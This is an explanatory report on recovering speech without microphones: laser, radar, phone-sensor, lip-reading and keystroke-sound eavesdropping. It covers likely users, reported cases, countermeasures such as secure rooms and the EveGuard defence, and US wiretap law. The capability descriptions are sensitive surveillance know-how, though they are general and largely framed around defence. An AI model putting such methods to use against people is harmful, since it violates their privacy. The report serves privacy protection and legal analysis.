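An unreliable transcript can still do harm by revealing what a conversation is about. A conversation about redundancies will mention jobs, payments and leaving dates many times, so someone could recognise the subject with half the words missing. The body-camera study supports this, although its recordings had much better sound. It concludes that AI transcripts are suitable for searching large amounts of footage by content, but not for uses that depend on who said what.

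An eavesdropper can learn some things about a speaker without recovering any words. Phone sensor data has often revealed whether a speaker was a man or a woman when it revealed little else. The *Side Eye* system also usually identified the right speaker, but only from voices it had been trained on. An eavesdropper with a list of a meeting's attendees and samples of their voices would have a similar advantage, but one listening to strangers would not.

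Repetition helps as well. If software recovers a word correctly with probability p each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting it right at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At full volume, Ji and colleagues recovered about 40% of content words exactly. At that rate, a name that comes up five times would be recovered correctly at least once in about 92% of conversations. The eavesdropper would still have to pick it out from the wrong guesses, which is easier if the right name appears twice and each wrong one only once.

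Errors are often not independent, though. If a surname is rare in the software's training data, the software may replace it with the same common name every time. The eavesdropper would then have good reason to believe the wrong name, because it was consistent.

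## Who could use these methods, and is there evidence that anyone does?

Intelligence services have the strongest reasons to use these methods, but the public evidence that they do is mostly warnings and second-hand testimony. Police use of human lip readers is much better documented, and one lip reader worked on more than 700 criminal trials. A search found no confirmed case of anyone outside a laboratory using machine learning to eavesdrop through vibration, radar echoes, silent video or the sound of typing. Most people who want to overhear a conversation have simpler options, such as a hidden microphone.

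### Intelligence services

Listening from outside is most useful against a guarded building, where someone planting a microphone might get caught. Intelligence services target such buildings and can afford to rent a room across the street and staff it with specialists for months. The equipment is cheap by their standards, since the laser vibrometers that Walker and Saxena tested cost less than $50,000 each.

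Some of the best-known claims about laser listening are warnings from officials. In July 2013 the Guardian held secret files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor. According to Gulf News' *Edward Snowden*, a visitor from the British intelligence agency GCHQ told the newspaper that Russians could use a laser to turn its plastic cups into microphones. In Camden New Journal's *'Meet me in Hong Kong with a Rubik's Cube'*, the Guardian's former editor Alan Rusbridger recalls a senior official giving a similar warning about Chinese spies and a glass of water. These may have been separate conversations. Neither account describes an actual case of laser listening. The government was also pressing the newspaper over the files, which gave officials a reason to make the danger sound immediate.

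A more specific claim concerns Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who lived for years in Ecuador's embassy in London. In *Affidavit presented before notary public* (2020), an anonymous former employee of UC Global, the Spanish company that guarded the embassy, says his boss, David Morales, told him that "our American friends" had aimed laser microphones at the embassy's windows, but that Assange's white-noise machine had stopped them from working. Computer Weekly's *'American friends' spied on Julian Assange in Ecuadorian Embassy, court hears* reports that a London court heard this testimony in 2020, while a Spanish judge was investigating the wider allegations.

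The witness doesn't claim to have seen a laser or heard a recording made with one. He put stickers on the windows, but their only link to a laser is what Morales told him. His evidence about ordinary bugs is much stronger, because he says he personally installed cameras with concealed sound recording and two hidden microphones, and kept copies of recordings. DW also describes hidden microphones in the embassy, based on an investigation by the Spanish newspaper El País. If the whole account is true, the operation still relied on microphones inside the building even though it had lasers outside.

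A British spying case gives a rare view of a spy ring's equipment. Six Bulgarians spied for Russia between 2020 and 2023, and police searched their homes after arresting them. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How prosecutors brought a Russian spy ring operating in the UK* lists 33 audio recorders, 55 visual recorders and several devices for intercepting phone and Wi-Fi signals. Some of the cameras were inside ties, pens and stuffed toys. The list names no laser microphone or listening radar, though its 110 "miscellaneous digital items" could include either. The group worked for Russian intelligence through an intermediary, so its equipment is a poor guide to what Russia's own officers use.

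The closest known precedent for listening to keys is from the 1950s. The former MI5 officer Peter Wright described how British intelligence used the clicks of a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London to work out the machine's settings. The operation needed a microphone near the machine and human listeners to interpret the clicks.

### Police and the courts

When American police intercept conversations, they mostly tap phones. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorised wiretaps in 2025, and those with cost data averaged $92,963 each. The summary doesn't mention lasers, radar or lip reading, but its three categories of surveillance (wire, oral and electronic) are too broad to rule them out.

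The poor results with live talkers are more likely than price to stop the police from using these methods, since one of Walker and Saxena's vibrometers would cost about half as much as an average wiretap.

Encryption could make other ways of listening more attractive. Police encountered it in 525 of the wiretaps reported for 2025 and failed to decrypt the messages in 486 of them. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but not the voice or the typing in the room. But police with a court order can also use a hidden microphone, which would give them far clearer sound than these methods.

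Lip reading has a long record in British courts. In *Regina v Luttrell; Regina v Dawson; Regina v Hamberger* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a jury may hear a lip reader's evidence if the judge warns that it may contain mistakes. One lip reader worked on more than 700 trials, for both prosecution and defence, using silent security footage and police tapes. The Independent's *CPS to stop using lip-reader after lawyer challenges her CV* reports that prosecutors later stopped using her because of a dispute over her qualifications, not a test of her accuracy. She said she watched sections of tape up to 60 times and included only words she was very confident about. The article gives no error rate for her work.

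Expert Witness' *Forensic Lip Reading* (2019), a guide from a company that provides the service, recommends telling the lip reader nothing about the case before the first viewing. A lip reader who expects to see a confession may find one. The guide also acknowledges that lip reading is a skill rather than a validated scientific method, so two experts may reach different answers. Software can work without case details, but withholding them does not stop its language model from biasing the transcript toward likely wording.

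The British government has paid for work on automating lip-reading. The University of East Anglia describes an early research project with the University of Surrey and the Home Office's scientific branch. The government's Defence and Security Accelerator later gave a contract to Liopa, a Belfast company. According to ADS's *Liopa selected for DASA behavioural analytics initiative*, the aim was to find specified words in video with little or no usable sound. Sync NI's *Belfast tech project to read lips from CCTV footage enters next phase* reports that a second phase followed. Both phases were development contracts, and a search found no announcement that police had put the software into use.

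Finding a few chosen words is easier than transcribing a conversation, but false alarms are a serious problem when the words are rare. "Bomb", "mop" and "pop" look the same on the lips. The share of alerts that are right is

correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alarms).

Suppose people in a city's footage speak a million words, of which ten are on a watch list. Software that caught eight of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the other words would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be right.

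The documented uses of AI on police and council camera footage concern what people look like and do, rather than what they say. According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, American police have searched footage at least hundreds of times for people matching descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) reports that two English councils, Preston and North Tyneside, each run more than 100 cameras that can recognise faces. Makers also advertise that these cameras can detect weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour", and buyers choose which functions to turn on. If a maker ever added working lip reading, existing customers might not need new cameras to use it.

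### Companies and private investigators

A company or private investigator could afford some of this equipment, but would also need a good position near the target and someone who could make the software work outside a laboratory. UC Global, which already had access to the embassy, allegedly used conventional surveillance methods.

Recovering typing from a call is different because a business rival may already be a legitimate participant. If noise suppression was weak, the rival could record a negotiation and later use a method like that of Okada and colleagues to work out what the other side typed. An employer has less need of the method because it can install software on its own laptops that records keystrokes directly.

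### App makers

App makers have the easiest access, because users choose to install their software. Once someone has built a working system, running it on another phone takes little extra effort. Ji and colleagues trained their recogniser on simulated phones, so an app maker who copied the approach would not need recordings from each victim's phone model. Building the system would still take expertise in both speech recognition and phone sensors.

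A phone's motion sensors give an app only limited access to speech. The phone's loudspeaker has to be playing the speech loudly, and even then the software misses about half the words. An app with permission to use the microphone would do far better, and many calling apps already have that permission. Motion sensors are therefore mainly useful when users have refused an app access to the microphone, or when its developer wants to avoid asking for it. A search found no documented case of an app recovering speech this way outside research.

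### Abusive partners and others at home

An abusive partner often has time alone in the home and perhaps the victim's passcode. They could hide an ordinary recorder or misuse the victim's phone and accounts without any knowledge of machine learning. Radar and laser methods take much more effort and offer little in return. Here too, a search found no reported case.

A published method could require less skill to use if someone turned it into a ready-made app. Many of the systems now exist only as research software, and some teams, including ISpyU's developers, have not released theirs.

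### How the alternatives compare

The table compares the methods that the same people could choose from. The entries are general, because each method varies widely in practice.

| Method | Access needed | What it can provide | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden microphone | Entry to the room | Clear speech from everyone nearby | The device itself |
| Spyware on a phone | The phone, or a flaw in its software | Speech, messages and location | Traces on the phone |
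| Compromised camera | The camera or its network | Pictures, and often sound | Records of who connected |
| Laser, radar or high-speed video | A suitable position outside and a responsive object inside | Mostly fragments, if the talker is live | Often nothing in the room |
| Motion sensors in a phone | An app on the phone | About half the words from a loud loudspeaker | The app itself |

A hidden microphone also gives a recording that a person can replay to check a name or a figure.

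Intelligence services often target cameras. The Week's *Israel spent years hacking Iran's traffic cameras to monitor Khamenei's movement* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Israel compromised nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras before the air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026. According to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, Russia has also hacked cameras in Ukraine, and Iran has hacked them in Israel. In these cases, the cameras were reportedly useful for learning where people lived and when they moved, rather than what they said. The security researcher Paul Marrapese points out in the Scientific American article that a hacked camera often comes with a microphone. Lip reading adds little when the microphone can pick up the conversation.

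### The Flock cameras that anyone could watch

An outsider may be able to get footage without hacking anything. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 Flock cameras were streaming on the internet. The technologist Benn Jordan and the security researcher Jon Gaines had found that the feeds required no username or password. A reporter stood under one of the cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone, while colleagues hundreds of miles away watched the same feed.

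The cameras were Condors, which can turn, tilt and zoom to follow people, and can zoom in on faces automatically. Visitors to the feeds could download 30 days of past video and change some settings. According to PetaPixel's *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025), access required a modern browser and "basic technical knowledge". Some of the exposed cameras were in Brookhaven, Georgia, which had a $348,000 contract with Flock that included 64 Condors.

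Flock told 404 Media that this was "a limited misconfiguration on a very small number of devices" and that it had fixed the problem. The OECD nonetheless classed the case as an incident in which harm had occurred, rather than a hazard, partly because the footage showed unattended children (*Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches*, 2025).

One feed was sharp enough to show that a man who had stopped beneath the camera was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. A camera that can resolve a phone screen at that distance might also capture the movement of a mouth. But no published test supports the claim of 80% accuracy on street footage that Barrientos repeated, and lip-reading software already struggles with conversations filmed from much closer. Someone who found these feeds could easily have obtained the video, but recovering speech from it would have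 been very hard.

### Why secret use would leave little trace

Unlike a hidden microphone, a camera or laser across the street may leave nothing in the room to discover, so the victim might learn that information had leaked without ever finding out how. Intelligence services also keep successful methods secret, because a target who knows about a method can guard against it. Official wiretap figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts don't fill this gap, because they leave out surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

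The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that intelligence services don't use these methods. It is somewhat better evidence that police don't, since they may have to explain in court how they obtained a recording, though they could avoid this by using a recovered fragment only as a lead. Ordinary criminals and abusive partners have easier alternatives, which is reason enough to expect few cases among them.

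### Why the components are widely available

Nearly all the technology in this field has ordinary uses. Engineers use laser vibrometers to look for faults in machines, and carmakers use millimetre-wave radar to detect obstacles. Similar radar can detect whether someone is in a room or has fallen. These uses complicate any ban on selling listening devices, because the parts are not made for listening.

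Lip-reading software is even more closely tied to its possible misuse, because products for assistance and surveillance do the same job. Uko describes lip reading as crucial for people with hearing impairments, who could benefit from systems like KAIST's. Liopa, the company with the government security contract, also developed Sravi, an app for patients who can mouth words but not speak, including COVID patients on assisted breathing. QUBIS, which promotes companies that grow out of research at Queen's University Belfast, lists healthcare, voice assistants, security and online authentication as markets for Liopa's lip-reading engine. Biometric Update's *Loose lips indeed AI system hears when people only mouth words* predicted that the real opportunity was in law enforcement, espionage, warfare and "surveillance marketing".

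The largest recent purchase in the area was for consumer devices. In January 2026 Apple bought Q.ai, an Israeli startup that works on silent speech, or words mouthed without sound. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) reports that Apple did not disclose the price and that the Financial Times put it at close to $2 billion. UploadVR's *Apple Acquired "Silent Speech" Startup Q.ai* puts it at $1.6 billion. At either price, it would be Apple's second-largest acquisition, after the headphone maker Beats.

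A patent filing describes a device that would shine infrared light on the user's face and infer words from tiny movements of the facial muscles, according to Privacy Guides' *Apple Acquires Q.ai Startup for "Silent" Voice Input* (2026). Someone could then ask a digital assistant a question on a crowded train without being overheard. Apple did not announce a product. Reuters' *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai* reports that Apple told reporters only that Q.ai had worked on helping devices understand whispered speech and on improving audio in difficult conditions. According to UploadVR, smart glasses are a likely use.

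Such a wearable would have advantages over an eavesdropper, because it could sit close to the face at a steady angle and a cooperative user could repeat a phrase that it transcribed wrongly. Good results from a wearable would therefore not mean that a camera across the street could do the same. The more immediate risk is to the wearer, because anyone who broke into the device could read its record of words that nobody nearby could hear.

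## What can people, buildings and device makers do to prevent it?

Most people can protect themselves cheaply by using headphones for private calls, leaving phones outside sensitive meetings, closing the curtains and letting a password manager fill in their passwords. Governments and defence contractors also build shielded rooms, which cost several times as much as ordinary offices. No single measure works against every method. Curtains block lasers but not radar, and soundproof walls don't protect against an app on the phone.

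An eavesdropper usually needs a sound, a surface that vibrates with it, a clear path to that surface, a sensor, and software that turns the readings into words. Each defence removes one of these or stops it from working.

| Link | Defence | Main cost | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound source | Headphones, lower volume, fewer typed passwords | Very little | Anyone |
| Vibrating surface | Clear desk | Very little | Anyone holding a sensitive meeting |
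| Vibrating surface | Masking noise on windows and walls | Equipment and discomfort | High-value targets |
| View | Curtains, covering the mouth | Daylight, awkwardness | Anyone holding a sensitive meeting |
| Radio path | Metal shielding in the walls | Major building work | High-value targets |
| Sensor | Keeping phones out of the room | Inconvenience | Anyone holding a sensitive meeting |
| Sensor | Limits on what apps can read | Some app features | Device makers |
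| Recognition software | Altering speech before a loudspeaker plays it | Computing power, slight loss of quality | Device makers, if the research becomes a product |

### Quieter sound and fewer light objects

Turning down the volume helps a lot, as Ji and colleagues' phone tests showed. Headphones help more, because the caller's voice no longer shakes the phone or the desk. mmEar and InjectEave still recovered speech from headphones, but both attacks worked well only at short range.

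Anand and Saxena could no longer see speech in a phone's accelerometer readings once the phone and the loudspeaker stood on separate surfaces, so putting a conference phone on its own stand should make the cups and phones on the meeting table shake much less. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* recommends keeping loudspeakers away from surfaces that vibrate easily or reflect radar well. It also suggests putting damping film or layered insulation on walls, windows and nearby objects, so that they move less when sound hits them.

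The insulation has to be on the surface itself. Chang, Sun and colleagues (2024) placed sound-insulating materials between a radar and a sheet of tinfoil in *EveGuard*, a study of how to protect speech played through loudspeakers. The radar still picked up the foil's vibration.

FCDO Services recommends a clear-desk policy, which leaves fewer objects to aim a laser at. Light packaging is the most important thing to remove, because sound moves light objects the most.

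### Blocking the view

Heavy curtains or blinds are good value because they block several methods at once. They hide cups from a laser, packets from a high-speed camera, lamps from a telescope and lips from a lip reader. A laser can still measure vibrations on the outside of the window, but Walker and Saxena's listeners recovered almost no words that way.

FCDO Services also advises against choosing offices overlooked by other buildings, especially high-rise flats. It puts the range of a laser attack at up to 500 metres, so a room may be exposed to buildings farther away than the one across the street. It does not expect the public to face such attacks routinely, but describes them as "not unknown" in corporate espionage.

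Covering the mouth with a hand or a sheet of paper removes most of what lip-reading software uses, because the software crops its picture to the mouth. Turning slightly away from the camera gives little protection, though the software recovers almost nothing from a full profile. Distance makes the mouth smaller in the picture, but a zoom lens can compensate, and the tests described earlier do not establish a safe distance.

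Someone who mutes the microphone on a video call to speak privately to a colleague is still showing their lips to everyone on the call. Current lip-reading software would probably recover little, given its results on Zoom conversations, but turning off the camera as well removes the risk.

### Secure rooms and masking noise

ODNI's *ICD 705 SCIFs*, a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, allows people to discuss the government's most sensitive intelligence only in an accredited room, known as a SCIF. The construction rules are in the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*. Designers should avoid windows where they can, particularly on the ground floor. Any windows must stay shut, block the view and keep sound in. The walls must muffle loud speech enough that someone outside hears it only faintly and cannot understand it. Rooms with amplified speech, such as video-conference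 rooms, must meet a higher standard.

Canada's federal police, the RCMP, use a measure that also counts the noise outside the room. The RCMP's *Special Discussion Area Construction Guide* (2024) gives it as

speech privacy = average sound reduction + average background noise outside,

with both in decibels, averaged over the frequencies of speech from 160 to 5,000 Hz. A room for Secret discussions needs a score of 80, at which a listener outside would catch a word or two about four times in an eight-hour day. Top Secret needs 85, or about once in two working days.

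The table uses the guide's laboratory figures to show how much background noise a room would need to score 80 if its whole boundary blocked sound only as well as the part listed.

| Part of the room | Average sound reduction | Noise needed outside |
|---|---|---|
| Single 3 mm window pane | 28.8 dB | 51 dB |
| Two 3 mm panes, 9 mm apart | 33.1 dB | 47 dB |
| Thick laminated glass, 100 mm gap, second thick pane | 49.6 dB | 30 dB |
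| Hollow metal door without seals | 17.0 dB | 63 dB |
| Two such doors with magnetic seals and a lobby between them | 50.6 dB | 29 dB |

The RCMP generally advises against glass in the walls of the most protected rooms, because making glass perform as well as the wall is difficult and expensive. It says leaks around doors are the main reason rooms fail.

If the walls don't block enough sound, builders can add masking noise. Under the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, they mount small loudspeakers or vibrating units on or near windows, doors, walls and air ducts, and make them louder than the voices inside. Someone then listens from outside while a colleague raises the volume until the listener can't understand the conversation.

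Masking can also interfere with a laser aimed at the window, because both the noise and the voice vibrate the glass and the laser measures the combined movement. If the noise vibrates the glass 10 decibels more strongly than the voice, the noise has ten times the voice's power. But noise at the window does much less to hide the vibration of a cup in the middle of the room, so the room still needs a curtain. The RCMP warns that too much background noise can make people uncomfortable and less productive.

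A room could pass the sound test under either set of rules and still leak speech to a sensor, because both are based on what a person outside can hear. The US specification's acoustic chapter covers accidental overhearing and "is not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception". The RCMP's criteria do not cover electronic surveillance or a listener who touches the wall.

Distance gives some protection against both people and sensors. The US specification allows a fence or protected zone that keeps outsiders out of earshot. The RCMP recommends surrounding the meeting room with storage rooms or lobbies that only authorised people can enter. Inside the room, talkers and loudspeakers should be well away from the outer wall. Moving a loudspeaker from half a metre to 4 metres from a window would make the sound at the glass about 18 decibels quieter in open air, but the reduction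 is smaller indoors because of echoes.

Restricting which devices people can bring into a room protects against many of these attacks, including those that use a phone's motion sensors, camera or loudspeaker. The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* rates calculators and receive-only pagers as low risk, devices whose recording and transmitting functions can be physically disabled as medium risk, and smartphones and cameras as high risk. These categories suit microphones and cameras better than sensors that pick up speech by accident. For an ordinary company, leaving every phone outside the room is simple and costs nothing.

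High-value targets can also have their rooms inspected. FCDO Services' *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* describes "sweeps" in which specialists look for hidden devices and for weaknesses in a room's security. A sweep can find a hidden microphone but is less likely to find a laser or radar outside the room. Looking for weaknesses, such as a window overlooked from outside, is more useful against those.

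### Shielding and jamming

A continuous layer of metal in the walls, floor, ceiling and doors can keep out both radar and the kind of radio signal that InjectEave sends into headphones.

A 2025 update to US rules requires stronger radio shielding within the structure of a secure room, along with measures against leaks through vibration, according to Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) in *Leasing SCIF Space*. They expect many existing rooms, perhaps most, to need a complete rebuild. Accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, gives a deadline of the end of 2028 and puts the cost at several times that of ordinary office space.

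Even a properly built secure room can be vulnerable to eavesdropping, although Fisher, a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes such rooms as immune to even the most sophisticated attempts. Shielding does not stop someone from carrying in a compromised device, and the specification's acoustic rules are not designed to stop technical interception.

Researchers have also proposed panels that change how radio waves bounce around a room. Chang and colleagues point out that such a panel has to face the eavesdropper's radar and be close to it (1.2 metres away in one study). The victim would therefore need to know where the radar was, and could then probably deal with it more directly.

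Jamming drowns out the radar's echoes by transmitting radio noise on the same frequencies. It can also disrupt other radars that use those frequencies, such as those in cars and fall detectors. Chang and colleagues, citing the US communications regulator, note that jamming is generally prohibited outside military use. It is therefore a poor choice even for a company with secrets to protect.

### Typing and passwords

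Muting the microphone while typing prevents anyone from recording the keys through the call. Strong noise suppression is the next best option because it can remove much of the typing sound. It is unclear how well this protects people, since Okada and colleagues switched noise suppression off and Harrison and colleagues used Zoom's lowest setting.

Extra sounds make it harder for software to work out what someone typed. If errors were independent, the false key presses in Maurya and colleagues' test would cut the software's chance of recovering a whole 12-character password from about 8% to under 2%. The researchers added those presses to the data rather than playing decoy clicks in a room, so the test is only indirect evidence that decoy clicks would work.

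A password manager gives better protection because it fills in the password without any typing. The user may still have to type the master password that unlocks it, though many managers accept a fingerprint instead. With a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key, a stolen password is not enough to log in. An eavesdropper might hear someone type the code, but it soon expires.

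These measures do not protect the text of an email or a contract, the kind of typing that software recovers most accurately. Someone writing something confidential can mute any call and keep other people's phones off the desk.

### What device makers can change

Android's limit on motion sensors did not cover readings that apps receive through the camera. A safer design would apply the limit wherever the phone's own software passes readings to an app. The camera software could still use fast readings itself. Apps that do their own video stabilisation would be worse off because they would no longer receive those readings.

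Permissions help only if users understand them. Someone who lets an app use the camera expects it to take pictures, not to collect a trace of the sound from the loudspeaker. Device makers could require separate approval for fast motion readings, though users can easily accept another pop-up without reading it. The privacy switches for the microphone and camera should also cut off any other sensor that can capture the same information.

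Researchers disagree about how well limiting a sensor to 200 readings a second protects speech. Ji and colleagues recovered only 2.3% of words at that rate, but Chang and colleagues report a word error rate of 20.3% from an accelerometer at the same rate, and recognised 82% of digits.

The difference probably comes from how much the eavesdropper knew. Chang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could collect training data in the victim's room with the same equipment. One of their speech collections is also a single person reading aloud, so the software may have been closely fitted to that voice. Ji and colleagues tested new voices on phones that had supplied no training data. The limit therefore seems to protect well against a stranger's app, but perhaps not against someone who has prepared for a particular victim.

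Makers can also reduce the vibration that reaches the sensor, for example by damping the case or by mounting the loudspeaker or the sensor on soft material. The sensor's mounting can't be too soft, because the sensor still has to follow the phone's movements.

Some researchers have used the phone's vibration motor to hide speech from the accelerometer. According to Chang and colleagues, this can drain the battery and annoy the person holding the phone.

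### Altering speech before it is played

EveGuard, a system by Chang and colleagues, changes speech slightly before a loudspeaker plays it, so that people can understand it but an eavesdropper's software cannot. Vibration sensors mostly pick up low frequencies, while human hearing is most sensitive between 1,600 and 4,000 Hz and much less sensitive below 500 Hz. EveGuard can therefore put most of the disturbance at low frequencies, where the sensor responds strongly and the listener hardly notices.

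The system makes two changes:

played sound = filtered speech + low-frequency noise.

The filter continually changes the balance of frequencies in ways that mislead recognition software. The added noise stays below 500 Hz and has about a fortieth of the speech's power.

A neural network sets both changes. To train it, the researchers built a second network that simulates what a radar, an accelerometer or an optical sensor would pick up from a given sound. They passed altered speech through this simulation and into several speech recognisers. The first network learned to make the recognisers fail while keeping the speech close to the original.

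The table shows the results on real sensors. The random noise was as strong as EveGuard's changes.

| Sensor | Word error rate, no defence | With random noise | With EveGuard | Digits recognised, no defence | With EveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 8.5% | 12.8% | 68.2% | 98% | 3% |
| Optical sensor | 12.2% | 20.5% | 73.2% | 92% | 3% |
| Accelerometer | 15.4% | 24.4% | 88.6% | 88% | 1% |

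Random noise had far less effect than EveGuard, so EveGuard works because of the design of its disturbance rather than its strength. The digit scores are below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the altered speech steers the software towards wrong answers rather than removing all trace of the digit. An error rate of 68% could still leave about a third of the words correct, enough to reveal the subject of some conversations.

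The cost in sound quality was small. Twenty-four volunteers rated the altered speech 4.59 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.69 for the original. When they heard what an eavesdropper would recover from it, 94.8% of responses reported nothing intelligible and the rest a few vague words. (The paper calls these shares of participants, but 24 people cannot divide that way.)

EveGuard processes sound in 50-millisecond pieces and takes up to 12 milliseconds on each. The total delay of up to 62 milliseconds is well within the 150 milliseconds that the researchers consider acceptable for internet calls. They measured the processing time on desktop computers with graphics cards, so a phone might be slower.

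They also used the radar to test EveGuard against attackers who had adapted to it. These attackers knew how EveGuard worked and had matching samples of protected and unprotected speech, but did not have its exact networks. With 30 minutes of samples, the most successful approach lowered the word error rate from 68.2% to 61.5% and raised digit recognition from 3% to 9%, still no better than guessing. The defence held up well, but the test did not cover attackers who had obtained the networks. Such attackers would be a greater concern if EveGuard became a common product.

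EveGuard cannot protect a person speaking in the room, because there is no recording to alter. It would not have protected the three volunteers around the table in *Who Speaks What from Afar*. Chang and colleagues consider eavesdropping on live speech unlikely in practice, citing Walker and Saxena's 2021 review. They suggest that a device could play a disturbing sound whenever it detects someone talking, but they have not built one.

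## Which laws apply to recovering speech without a microphone?

Many laws against secret listening apply regardless of the device used. In the United States, someone who aims a laser at a window to recover a conversation very probably commits the same federal crime as someone who hides a microphone in the room. These laws fit less well when someone reads lips from silent video or works out what a person typed from the sound of the keys, because lawmakers wrote them mainly for sound and electronic messages. A search found no court ruling on lip reading by software.

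### The US Wiretap Act

The Wiretap Act, a federal law from 1968, makes it a crime to intercept private speech, phone calls or electronic messages without permission, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions*, an "oral communication" is speech from "a person exhibiting an expectation that such communication is not subject to interception", in circumstances that justify the expectation. "Intercept" means using a device for "the aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication.

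In 1986, Congress added the words "or other" to the Wiretap Act's definition of "intercept", which had covered only "aural" acquisition. The old wording was a poor fit for software that turns vibrations directly into text, but the present wording doesn't require anyone to hear the speech. Using a laser to recover speech from a window fits the definition well, and so does using a radar aimed at a paper bag. Trying to intercept speech is also an offence, so an eavesdropper who recovers only noise may still have broken the law.

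The 1986 changes also narrowed the meaning of "contents", which had included who was speaking and the fact that a conversation took place. The term now covers only information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of the communication. Under this definition, an app that uses motion sensors only to work out whether a speaker is a man or a woman probably does not intercept anything.

Most of the phone attacks recover a distant caller's voice from a loudspeaker, and these attacks are harder to classify. The Act protects a phone call as a "wire communication", and it defines the transfer of a voice to include "the point of reception". This suggests that the Act still protects the call as it comes out of the phone. A defendant could reply that the call has already arrived by the time the loudspeaker shakes the phone's case.

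Federal law lets people record a conversation if they take part in it or have one participant's consent, unless the purpose is a crime or another legal wrong. Permission to use a phone's camera is hardly consent to collect a caller's words, though an app maker might argue that the phone's owner consented by installing the app.

Timing may matter too, because many of these systems save the raw signal and extract the words later. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual entry, *Definition—"Intercept"*, limits interception to acquiring a communication while it takes place. An eavesdropper could argue that a file of gyroscope readings contained no words until software transcribed it a week later. A court might answer that the file held the words all along, like a tape in a language the eavesdropper doesn't understand. No court seems to have decided this question.

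### Lip reading from silent video

American courts have held that the Wiretap Act does not cover silent video, but the best-known cases did not involve lip reading. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Koyomejian* (1992), the FBI had hidden microphones and silent cameras in a Los Angeles gold and jewellery business that it suspected of laundering drug money. The tapes from the cameras showed nine of the defendants receiving, counting and packing cash. The court held that the Act did not apply to the filming, relying partly on a 1986 Senate report, according to which police who filmed a meeting with their own cameras would not be intercepting anything unless they also recorded the sound.

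The result could be different if someone used the video to recover speech. When two people talk in a closed office, their words are an oral communication, and software that reads their lips arguably acquires the contents by "other" means. The Ninth Circuit also relied on a 1977 Supreme Court decision about devices that record dialled numbers. That decision depended on the devices acquiring nothing by ear, but by the time of *Koyomejian* Congress had removed the requirement that contents be acquired by ear.

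The other side has good arguments too. The Ninth Circuit adopted an earlier judge's view that silent video cannot intercept an oral communication. The Senate report distinguished between picture and sound, not between what people do and what they say. American judges also tend to resolve serious doubt about what a criminal law means in the defendant's favour.

### Typing

The sound of typing is not an oral communication, because nobody utters it. It may not be an "electronic communication" either, since the Act requires a transfer by a system that affects interstate or foreign commerce. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in California dismissed a charge over a device that recorded keystrokes from a keyboard cable, because the signals travelled only from the keyboard to the computer. Other courts have questioned that decision. Recording typing with a microphone on the desk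 fits the Act's wording even less well, because the microphone picks up the noise of the keys rather than the signal in the cable.

Typing heard over a call travels through a communications system, but federal law usually allows a participant in the call, such as a business rival, to record it. This exception would not protect someone who records the call to steal a password and break into an account. Using the password would also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

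Victims also have less protection in court if a judge classes their typing as electronic communication. The Wiretap Act bars illegally intercepted wire and oral communications from evidence, but that rule does not mention electronic ones.

### Selling the equipment

A separate section of the Act, 18 U.S.C. § 2512, bans making, selling or possessing devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secret interception. Violations also carry up to five years in prison.

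The word "primarily" excludes many devices. In *U.S. v. Schweihs*, a 1978 appeal, the defendant had a homemade amplifier in a small plastic case. Government experts testified that it was intercepting signals at a telephone junction box. The court still overturned the conviction for possessing it, because this section depends on what a device's design makes it useful for, not on how someone uses it. The court concluded that Congress had deliberately left general-purpose electronics out of the section.

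By that reasoning, the ban does not cover an engineer's laser vibrometer, a car radar, an ordinary camera, or lip-reading software for patients who cannot speak. It probably does cover a laser sold specifically for listening through windows, unless the buyer is a government agency, because the section exempts official use. This may be why the manufacturer that Walker and Saxena mention sells its long-range device only to police and government agencies.

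Splitting a device into parts may not avoid the ban. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Electronic, Mechanical, or Other Device"* includes sets of parts that someone could readily assemble into an interception device. Software can also count as an interception device. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, a phone-spying app, pleaded guilty to selling and advertising such a device and received a $500,000 fine.

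The advertising rule is broader than the rest of the section because it covers any device advertised for secret interception. A company could therefore sell a radar for detecting falls, but not advertise it for listening to the neighbours. The rule might not stop someone from advertising lip-reading software for spying, because it is unsettled whether lip reading counts as interception.

### When police do the listening

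American police also have to follow the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth to hear a man placing bets. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and needed a warrant, even though the device never entered the booth. Courts now apply a test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion. The person must actually expect privacy, and society must regard that expectation as reasonable.

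The phone booth in *Katz* was partly glass, so anyone could see the caller. The Supreme Court reasoned that he had gone in to keep out "the uninvited ear", not "the intruding eye". Lip-reading software weakens that distinction because it recovers speech from video. In *United States v. Andonian* (1990), a judge in the Central District of California observed that *Katz* concerned "communications and their interception, not optical surveillance", but admitted that the distinction was "somewhat formal".

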